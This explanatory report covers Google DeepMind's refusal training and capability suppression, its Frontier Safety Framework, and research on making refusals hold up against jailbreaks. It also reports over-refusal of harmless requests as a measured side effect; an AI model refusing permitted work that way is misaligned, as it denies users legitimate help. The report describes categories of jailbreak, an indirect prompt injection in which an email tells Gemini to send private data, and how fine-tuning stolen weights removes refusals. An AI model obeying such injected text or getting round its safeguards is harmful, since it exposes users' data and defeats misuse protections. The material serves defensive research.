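# Refusal training and capability suppression as safeguards against misuse at Google DeepMind

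## What did Google DeepMind propose in 2025 to stop misuse at the level of the model?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) proposed that Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, change its AI models in two ways to stop people from using them to do serious harm. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Capability suppression makes a model unable to perform a dangerous task, whether or not the underlying knowledge is gone. Shah, Irpan and colleagues had doubts about both methods and wanted other protections around them.

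### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model such as Gemini learns in two stages. During pre-training, it predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of documents, and each error leads to adjustments in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. It gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including any virology or network security in the documents. After pre-training, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then shapes how it responds to users, using examples of good answers and judgments about which of two answers is better.

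Models learn to refuse requests during post-training. If a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank and requests the recipient's password, a model with refusal training declines and may offer to explain how to spot such emails. It should still help someone who teaches office staff about fraud. Refusing a harmless request like that one is called over-refusal.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, for instance by disguising the request or setting it in a fictional scene. Developers worry most about requests involving cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

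Refusal training and capability suppression are model-level safeguards because training builds the protection into the model's weights. System-level safeguards are outside the model. Examples include a separate program that screens messages and a rule about who may have an account.

### Misuse and severe harm

Shah and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and have in mind a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks largely by who, if anyone, means harm. Misuse is when a user deliberately gets the system to help cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment is when the AI system itself knowingly acts against that intent. They leave aside harm that an AI system causes unknowingly and harm that arises from interactions among many actors.

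They also consider only severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold open and think society should set it, not Google DeepMind. A fatal crash of a self-driving car falls below it, since ordinary cars kill people regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity lies well above it. The fraudulent email above would not count as severe harm, though the same kind of training produces the refusal.

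The plan is precautionary because of this restriction. Developers can release most technologies in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Shah and colleagues think this approach is right for most AI risks too, but it fails where the first incident could be a catastrophe. Acting early also has a drawback, which they call the evidence dilemma. Precautions taken before the evidence is available may turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary.

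Google DeepMind argues that AI makes deliberate catastrophe more likely because it could weaken the institutions that now prevent it. Police, intelligence services, law and social norms make such attacks hard to carry out and unattractive to attempt. A capable AI system could give one person weapons expertise and a large workforce, so that person would need fewer accomplices. It could also help attackers avoid surveillance, although the company concedes that it might help the people watching for them just as much. Defences also take years to adapt to a new technology.

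They rate biology the most serious of the CBRN risks because contagion can spread the damage, defence is difficult and the barrier to entry is relatively low. They see "significant uncertainty" in how much AI would contribute. When they wrote, most publicly known misuse of generative AI involved deepfakes, scam calls and other manipulation of information.

### Blocking access to dangerous capabilities

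Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse is to make it "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors to reach a model's dangerous capabilities. They might prompt the deployed model, retrain it through a fine-tuning service (which lets customers train a model further on their own data), or steal the weights and run the model themselves. The two model-level safeguards are the innermost layer of protection.

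Shah and colleagues call refusal training "safety post-training" or "harmlessness post-training". Developers want a model to be both helpful and harmless, but a model that refused every request would be perfectly harmless and also useless. The training therefore has to improve the model's ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones, and then make it reliably withhold help in the harmful cases. They add in their extended abstract that the developer would also have to make the model resistant to jailbreaks. This is a demanding condition, because someone who intends severe harm has every reason to rephrase a refused request, and the model still has the knowledge it withheld.

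Capability suppression would remove that knowledge from the model, or at least prevent its use. Google DeepMind set a demanding standard for complete removal: restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Attempts to meet this standard in a trained model are usually called unlearning. The extended abstract calls removal the ideal, but says it "has so far remained elusive technically" and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. For example, a model that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens would be little help to people developing vaccines against them.

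For these reasons Shah and colleagues settle for the looser notion of suppression. They argue that even partial success would reduce risk by making a capability harder to restore, particularly when the developer keeps the weights private and users reach the model only through an interface. This is reasonable, but it makes the value of suppression depend on how well the developer guards the weights. In April 2025, refusal training was already in everyday use, though Shah and colleagues did not take its robustness for granted, and nobody had shown that capability suppression, the stronger method, worked fully.

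They therefore surround the model with further protections, an approach called defence in depth. If the layers fail in different circumstances, an attacker has to defeat several at once.

Developers can use monitoring to detect users who are trying to reach a dangerous capability. Monitors range from small classifiers that analyze the model's internal activity, which are fast and use little compute, to human reviewers, who are slow but may be harder to fool. When a monitor flags a user, the developer can end the conversation, insert an instruction that steers the model towards refusing, or switch the user to a weaker model. Stricter monitoring catches more misuse but also flags more innocent questions.

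Access restrictions limit who can use a dangerous capability. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers could check users' identity documents and ask for a statement of intended use, an idea they take from banks, which must by law establish who their customers are. They also describe combining this vetting with capability suppression. A developer could give the public a version of the model without the capability and give approved researchers the full version through a separate, secured channel. That would weaken the objection about beneficial uses, provided developers can produce the reduced version.

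Securing the weights protects all the other layers. Anyone who has a copy can often remove refusals with a little further training, and can run the model without monitoring. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) likewise states that access to the weights allows most safeguards to be removed. Shah and colleagues recommend giving as few employees as possible access to the weights, for as short a time as possible, hardening the software they use, and eventually keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs.

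The plan's outermost layer, societal readiness, lies outside the AI system. It uses AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by patching vulnerable infrastructure or detecting an epidemic early, so that an attacker who gets help from a model still finds the attack difficult.

### Deciding when the safeguards are needed

These protections slow development and block some good uses along with the bad. Shah and colleagues therefore propose capability gating, in which the developer first finds out whether a model is capable of enabling severe harm and applies the full set of protections only if it is.

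The procedure begins with threat modelling. Analysts work out how a model's abilities could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, including who the attacker is, what he lacks, and which part of the missing expertise a model could supply. From these scenarios they derive a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase an attacker's ability to do severe harm compared with existing tools. Evaluators then test the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. They might use multiple-choice questions, let the model attempt a task with software tools, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform a difficult task with the model's help.

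Evaluators need stand-in tasks because nobody can ethically test whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a biological weapon, but these tasks leave room for error. Google DeepMind notes that a threshold such as "meaningfully" increasing an amateur's ability is abstract, and that turning it into a test score takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. Since evaluators cannot test continuously, they also need a safety margin, meaning a score that a model reaches some months before the threshold, so that the developer has time to prepare.

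A low score can also mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with software tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Shah and colleagues therefore want evaluators to try about as hard as a motivated attacker would. They also want them to test versions of the model without safeguards that suppress its capabilities, since a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for an inability. They leave open the question of how much effort is enough.

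The evaluation results determine what the developer has to show. In either case, the developer presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Safety cases come from other safety-critical fields, and Shah and colleagues take their definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard.

An inability safety case is an argument that the model could not contribute to severe harm even if a user got past every refusal. The evidence is that the model fails the stand-in tasks. While this argument holds, the quality of the refusals hardly matters for severe harm, though a jailbreak would still be embarrassing. In early 2025 the authors believed it held, because early evidence suggested that existing models did not meaningfully help a bad actor cause severe harm.

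Once a model has the capability, the developer needs a control safety case (called a "red teamed" safety case in the extended abstract), which is an argument that the safeguards together keep the risk tolerably low. The evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards to find where they fail. The red team takes an assumption the argument depends on, for example that a classifier detects questions about a certain step in making a weapon, and looks for counterexamples. If it finds any, the developer must repair the safeguard or show that the argument still holds without that assumption.

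A control case is much harder to make than an inability case. It relies on safeguards such as refusal training and suppression, so any doubt about them also applies to the case. A real attacker may spend far more effort than the red team did, so the red team's failure to break in proves little by itself. To compensate, Shah and colleagues propose telling the testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the safeguards during the test, and they want testers who had no part in building the safeguards. They acknowledge that red-teaming measures how difficult it is to reach a capability, and that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

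### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind puts this approach into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of company protocols that predates the paper by almost a year. The company lists four versions, dated 17 May 2024 (1.0), 4 February 2025 (2.0), 22 September 2025 (3.0) and 17 April 2026 (3.1). Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). A footnote in that version refers readers to the misuse chapter of the 2025 paper for the safeguards themselves.

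Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a capability level at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and sets the CCL at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. For example, a model reaches the CBRN level when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is the improvement over what those actors could do without generative AI. The company also sets an alert threshold below each CCL to flag when a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

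The successive versions changed both the list of dangers and the procedure:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Introduced CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Recommended a security level for each CCL; required an approved safety case before general release of a model that reaches a misuse CCL |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Added a CCL for harmful manipulation; extended the treatment of misalignment |
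| 3.1, April 2026 | Added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe harm |

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind applies the inability argument by treating a model that reaches none of these levels as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches a misuse CCL, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and add a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the result before any external release. The evidence considered may include refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks.

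Google DeepMind may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can conclude that its own release adds little risk. Shah and colleagues had argued that because an attacker can switch to the least protected model, all leading developers need to adopt the safeguards. The company's reasoning is defensible for a single release, but if every developer adopted it, one weakly protected model could lower the standard for the rest.

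Frontier Risk's outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower tier but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That judgment matters more as it becomes harder to argue that the models lack dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, Google admitted that it "cannot rule out" that its newest model, without safeguards, approaches the CCLs for cyber attacks and for biological information, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

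## How can refusals be made to withstand jailbreaks?

A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request will often answer the same request when it is disguised. Developers can reduce this weakness by training the model on disguised requests, or by disrupting the internal activity that produces harmful answers. In the best published results, such training cut the success rate of known jailbreaks from well over half to a few per cent. Attacks designed to defeat a particular defence succeed more often, and some methods make the model refuse many more harmless requests.

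Shah and colleagues list several kinds of jailbreak. Role-play attacks ask the model to answer as a character who has no rules. Instruction overrides tell the model to disregard the developer's safety instructions. Obfuscation hides the harmful request inside a task that looks harmless. Many-shot attacks exploit a model's ability to pick up new behaviour from examples in a long prompt, and preliminary evidence suggests larger models are more vulnerable to them. In automated search, a program changes the text or an accompanying image repeatedly until the model complies. Text found this way on openly available models has sometimes worked on closed ones too.

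### Training on attacks

The basic defence is adversarial training. The developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, trains the model to behave correctly on them, and then searches again, since the retrained model may have other weak points. Researchers used the method early on for image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry and colleagues expressed it as one optimization problem with two opposing parts:

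$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for the correct response. The loss L measures how far the model's response is from y. Inside the brackets, an attacker searches a set S of permitted changes to the input for the change δ that makes the loss largest. Outside them, the developer adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. For a jailbreak, x is a harmful request, δ is the disguise and y is a refusal.

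Both parts are harder with language models. With images, researchers can define S as all changes below a certain size, but nobody can list every way to disguise a request in words, and the training doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse disguises outside S. The search is also slower. A program can alter a pixel by a tiny amount and measure the effect, whereas in text it has to swap one word or word fragment for another.

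*HarmBench* (2024), a test suite for attacks and refusals by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced an adversarial training method called R2D2. They used it to train Zephyr 7B, a small open model, to refuse despite strings of text that an automated search method, GCG, generated during training to break its refusals. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 chips. Afterwards, every attack in the suite succeeded less often against the model, and only two of the other models tested had a lower average attack success rate. Success rates fell much less for some attacks than for others, so Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers might need to train models against several kinds of attack at once.

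*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later showed that an R2D2 model, which was trained against GCG, resisted that attack much better than others. GCG got answers to only 7.8% of harmful requests, while two attacks that use another language model to reword the request got answers to 59.9% and 68.7%.

The effect of adversarial training on helpfulness is disputed. Mazeika and colleagues reported that it preserved general performance. In the later measurements, the R2D2 model scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a standard model of the same family scored 7.60. The two models also differed in the rest of their post-training, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

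### Searching inside the model

Latent adversarial training keeps the two-part loop but moves the attack from the prompt to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper and colleagues studied it as a protection against failures that developers have not found before release. Ordinary adversarial training needs examples of successful attack prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that searching the activations can expose a weakness without such examples. The hope is that many disguises lead to similar internal states, so that a model trained to behave well in those states will also resist disguises nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues found better resistance to new classes of attack in both image and language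 models, but in some cases training for robustness left a model weaker against new kinds of failure.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a more specific goal. In the earlier version, the attacker only tried to push the model away from the right answer. In theirs, the attacker pushes it towards a particular harmful one:

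$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The function f is the part of the model before the altered layer, and g is the part after it. For each harmful request x, the attacker finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that brings the model closest to giving the harmful answer ỹ. The developer then trains the model to give the refusal y despite that change. In practice, the researchers altered four layers spread through the network. They also trained the model to keep its original behaviour on ordinary conversations, so that it would not learn to refuse everything.

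Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and compared it with further refusal training on the same kind of data. Attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer originally succeeded 48.8% of the time. Refusal training alone reduced this to 13.5%, and the latent method reduced it to 6.8%. For PAIR, one of the attacks that rewords requests, refusal training raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the latent method lowered it to 3.3%. With the latent method, the success rates of the other attacks fell below 1%. The model was also trained against changes to its embeddings, the numerical form in which text enters the network, so these gains reflect both kinds of training.

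The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training. R2D2, which Sheshadri and colleagues ran on the older Llama 2, took more than 6,500 times as much, mostly because its search through text is slow. The attacks' true success rates may be lower than reported, since the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" their automatic grader counted were false alarms. But they also found prompts by hand that still got past the trained model.

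### Disrupting harmful answers

Zou and colleagues' own defence, representation rerouting, trains the model so that the internal activity behind a harmful answer no longer leads to a usable answer, and it does this without searching for attacks. They reasoned that a user can disguise a request in endless ways, but the model must still produce the harmful answer, and the activity behind that answer should be much the same whatever the disguise.

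The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on two sets of text. One set contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and whatever else the model should go on doing. The loss has a term for each:

$$L = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Here h₀ stands for the activations of the frozen model and h for those of the model being trained. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On a harmful text, the first term pushes the new activations away from the original ones until they are at right angles, and then has no further effect. On a harmless text, the second term penalises any difference between the two models. During training, the first term's coefficient shrinks and the second's grows, so the emphasis moves from disrupting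 harmful answers to preserving everything else. If the trained model later begins a harmful answer, its output should turn into a refusal or nonsense.

Shah and colleagues describe the method as steering activations away from a single "jailbreak vector". The published algorithm is more complicated, since it makes a new comparison of the two copies for each harmful text.

For a model that already refused well, Zou and colleagues deleted the users' requests from the harmful set and left only the answers. With the requests included, such a model would rarely have reached the internal states behind a harmful answer, so the training would have had little to act on. They also put refusals among the texts to preserve, so that the training wouldn't damage the model's ability to refuse.

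Across ten tests, one with plain requests and nine with different attacks, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B, which had weaker refusals initially. Zou and colleagues had not trained on these attacks, which makes the result more impressive than a similar figure for R2D2 would be. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1, but the Llama model refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%. A model trained on one category of harm resisted requests in distant categories less well, and the work covered only single-turn conversations.

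The original tests of circuit breakers included attacks on the model's embeddings, as a stand-in for the worst an attacker could do. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached a 100% success rate. The attack requires the model's weights, so a customer using a company's interface could not carry it out, and Schwinn grants that the finding may not apply directly to such settings. The finding still refutes the claim that the defence holds in the worst case, and it matters for any model whose weights are public or stolen.

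Developers can also use the internal signs of a harmful answer without retraining the model. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise these signs and cut the answer off. On five of the tests, the classifier reduced the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting reduced it to 3.1%. The attackers in that comparison did not know about the classifier, so the 6.8% figure overstates how well the classifier works.

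### Consistency training at Google DeepMind

Models usually respond correctly when the user asks plainly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper, therefore trains the model to answer a disguised request (the "wrapped prompt") as it answers the plain version (the "clean prompt"). Rohin Shah and Alex Irpan, who led the author list of the 2025 safety paper, both worked on this one.

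Their main reason was that developers usually teach refusals from a fixed collection of model answers, which goes stale. If the company changes its rules about what the model should refuse, the old examples teach the wrong policy. The examples may also come from an older, weaker model, and imitating them may make the new one worse. If the current model writes its own examples, the developer can regenerate them whenever the rules or the model change.

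The first of the two versions tested was bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had invented to reduce biased reasoning. BCT trains the model's written output. The model first answers each clean prompt, and the developer then trains it, in a single pass through the data, to repeat that answer word for word when given the wrapped prompt.

Activation consistency training (ACT), their own invention, works on the model's activations while it reads the prompt, before it has written anything. Its loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations:

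$$\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here t is a position in the text and l is a layer. The activations for the clean prompt come from the model before training and stay fixed, so training changes only how the model processes the wrapped prompt. The comparison covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable.

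A preliminary experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, gave the researchers reason to expect this version to work well. Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, resisted the wrong answer 49% of the time when the question included the user's opinion. This rose to 86% when the researchers copied in the activations from the same question without the opinion.

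For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped them in several ways, including role play, added text and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the original request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They trained four Gemma models, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

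They measured attack success on two collections. ClearHarm yielded 1,068 jailbreak prompts, and WildguardTest supplied 2,040 that human annotators had labelled. To measure over-refusal they used 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, all harmless requests that look harmful. For comparison, they also trained the model on refusals from the previous Gemini generation, and with direct preference optimization, which makes a good answer more likely relative to a bad one. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

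| Additional training | ClearHarm: attacks that succeeded | WildguardTest: attacks that succeeded | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT (words) | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT (activations) | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference optimization | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
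| Refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT almost eliminated the jailbreaks in ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, up from almost none. Those requests are borderline cases, so they don't represent typical use, and there are so few of them that the true share the model would answer could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Irpan and colleagues chose the training run with the best balance on separate validation tests, and they note that other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. They expect that adding examples of borderline requests with helpful answers, which is standard practice, would fix the over-refusal. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

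BCT reduced helpfulness less in other models. On Gemma 3 27B, it cut ClearHarm successes from 76.4% to 11.0%, left the XSTest result unchanged and lowered the share of WildJailbreak requests answered from 97.1% to 89.4%. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, a third of the ClearHarm attacks still worked after BCT.

ACT disappointed the researchers, who had expected it either to be impossible to train or to clearly beat BCT. It did neither. It barely changed answers to WildJailbreak prompts, but half the ClearHarm attacks still succeeded on Gemini. Combining the two methods worked about as well as BCT alone. ACT and BCT worked about equally well against sycophancy.

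The case for fresh examples is also weaker for jailbreaks than for sycophancy. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals from 2.0 Flash worked reasonably well, stopping fewer attacks than BCT but preserving more helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older model may not have been outdated enough for its refusals to hurt the newer one's performance. With fresh examples, developers would still avoid having to rewrite the dataset whenever the policy changes.

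Consistency training can only reinforce what the model already does. If the model answers a dangerous request when the user asks plainly, the method will make it answer the disguised version more reliably too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by filtering out such cases. Their evaluation relied on an imperfect judge, a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a sample of difficult cases, the researchers agreed with it 91% of the time about unsafe answers and 79% of the time about refusals of harmless requests. The test jailbreaks included some kinds absent from training, but they came from fixed collections, and Irpan and colleagues report no attacks that a program had optimized against the retrained model.

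### Ranking instructions

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy addresses a different weakness, which is that a model reads text from several sources and may obey all of it. In an AI application, the developer writes a system message, the user writes requests, and tools such as web search add text from strangers. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system message over the user's requests, and the user's requests over text from tools.

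The training has to teach a model when to obey instructions below the system message, because a model that ignored all of them would be useless. For instructions that fit the developer's purpose, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across the levels and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top. For instructions that conflict with that purpose, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse where that was impossible. This second method is similar to the consistency training that Google DeepMind tried later.

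Wallace and colleagues improved robustness by up to 63% on their main tests, while general capabilities stayed about the same. Resistance to jailbreaks also rose by more than 30%, even though they deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests of over-refusal, one of which consists of requests written in the style of jailbreaks. They expect this to have little effect in typical use, and they acknowledge that powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

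A ranking of instructions may be of limited help against misuse. It protects the developer's instructions from the user, and the instructions of both from third parties. Someone who asks for help with a weapon may not be contradicting any instruction, and Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often involve no such conflict. They also report in their appendix that they placed the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest authority in the ranking. The improvement must therefore have come from something else, perhaps a general tendency to refuse text that looks like an attack, which would explain why the model also refused harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

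Later work has mostly refined the ranking of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious than those near the bottom. According to its survey, no earlier published method used more than three or four levels.

### What adaptive attacks did to Gemini's training

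Google DeepMind has used adversarial training in a released model, Gemini 2.5, to defend against prompt injection by third parties, which is a different threat from misuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, not the attacker. For example, a user might ask Gemini to summarise his email when one of the messages contains a stranger's instruction to send private data elsewhere. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a model that never produced harmful content could follow such an instruction, because sending an email is a legitimate action.

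Google DeepMind built the training data in three steps. First, it generated many varied artificial conversations in which Gemini used tools and had access to invented private details, such as passport numbers. Next, it ran automated attacks to produce thousands of injected instructions that worked. Finally, it generated correct responses by adding a warning to the model's prompt, and kept only those in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. Gemini then learned to respond this way without the warning. Google DeepMind also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good behaviour.

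In a first test, Gemini 2.5 appeared much more resistant to prompt injections than Gemini 2.0. The researchers used 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

They then let three search methods optimize new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. TAP and Actor-Critic use language models to write and improve natural-sounding text, while Beam Search adds random fragments. The email tool had been part of the training data and the calendar tool had not. The table gives the success rate of the best injection that each method found:

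| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, and some of the improvement carried over to the unfamiliar tool. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. Even these tests may overstate its robustness, because the same search methods were used to generate the training data.

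The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues had noticed that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they think this partly explains why the natural-language attacks remained so effective. They report no noticeable loss of general ability, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's strong position on a public leaderboard, but that position does not show how the model would have done without the training.

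Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information helped more in the worst case. With the warning, TAP's success rate with the calendar was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning would be awkward in a real product, where users sometimes want the model to pass on private information, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against more complex attacks than in their simple test. They recommend adversarial training as one layer of defense among several.

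These percentages cannot be used to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed. Shi and colleagues explain that jailbreaks are, if anything, easier to search for, because many different answers would satisfy the attacker, whereas an injection has to trigger one exact action with the right data. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is still relevant to misuse. The 2.9% that Irpan and colleagues measured on ClearHarm came from a fixed set of jailbreaks, just as the 18% in the first Gemini test came from a fixed set of attacks, but a person intent on severe harm would keep adapting the attack.

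## Can a dangerous capability be removed from a model?

An attacker who gets past every refusal still gains little if the model does not know the answer. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing dangerous text from the data before training. They can also gather the knowledge in one part of the network during training and later delete that part, or edit the finished model. In published tests, edits to finished models have mostly hidden the knowledge, and a modest amount of further training has restored most of it. Filtering the data has withstood further training much better, but researchers have shown this only for small models and one area of biology.

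### The gold standard

Shah and colleagues consider a capability fully removed only if restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Suppose a model with no knowledge of virology needs a month of training to become useful to an attacker. If a model whose virology knowledge was suppressed needs only an afternoon, the developer has made the knowledge harder to reach but has not removed it.

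Meeting this standard would remove the head start that an attacker gets from a stolen or published model. It would not by itself make the attack difficult, since teaching the material to a model that never learned it might also take little effort.

Shah and colleagues accept weaker suppression for a model that users can reach only through an interface (an API). Someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model for as long as they like, and they need to succeed only once, because they can then keep using or sharing the restored copy. An API customer can only send prompts and perhaps use a fine-tuning service, which the developer can monitor or switch off. Suppression that an hour of retraining would undo may still stop that customer.

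### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning dangerous information is to remove the relevant documents before pre-training. Shah and colleagues noted that the developer would have to label every piece of training data as harmful or harmless, which is expensive, and that some of the labels would be wrong.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that at least the expense of filtering training data is manageable. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained only on filtered data.

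They took a measurable stand-in for dangerous biology from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to the real hazard, such as background an attacker would need first, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish, and the scores were similar to those on the public set.

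The filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents related to the WMDP biology questions. A simple program then searches all the training data and lets through any document with fewer than two of these terms. This clears more than 90% of the documents at almost no cost.
2. A small classifier, which has learned from examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to drop. This second look rescues harmless texts that happen to contain words such as "pathogen".

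The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. O'Brien and colleagues still skipped it for the main part of pre-training, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. They dropped every document that the word search had caught, 8.42% of the total. For the final phase, which concentrates on better and more specialized text, they tried filtering with and without the classifier. The word search alone removed 9.36% of the documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%.

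The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues also tested them on the filtered topics, but first had to change the WMDP biology questions, because a model can score 46% on them just by picking the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second, stricter version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

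### Resistance to further training

The more important result is that filtered models better resist attackers who have the weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on the documents behind the biology questions, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two H200 chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Those safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps.

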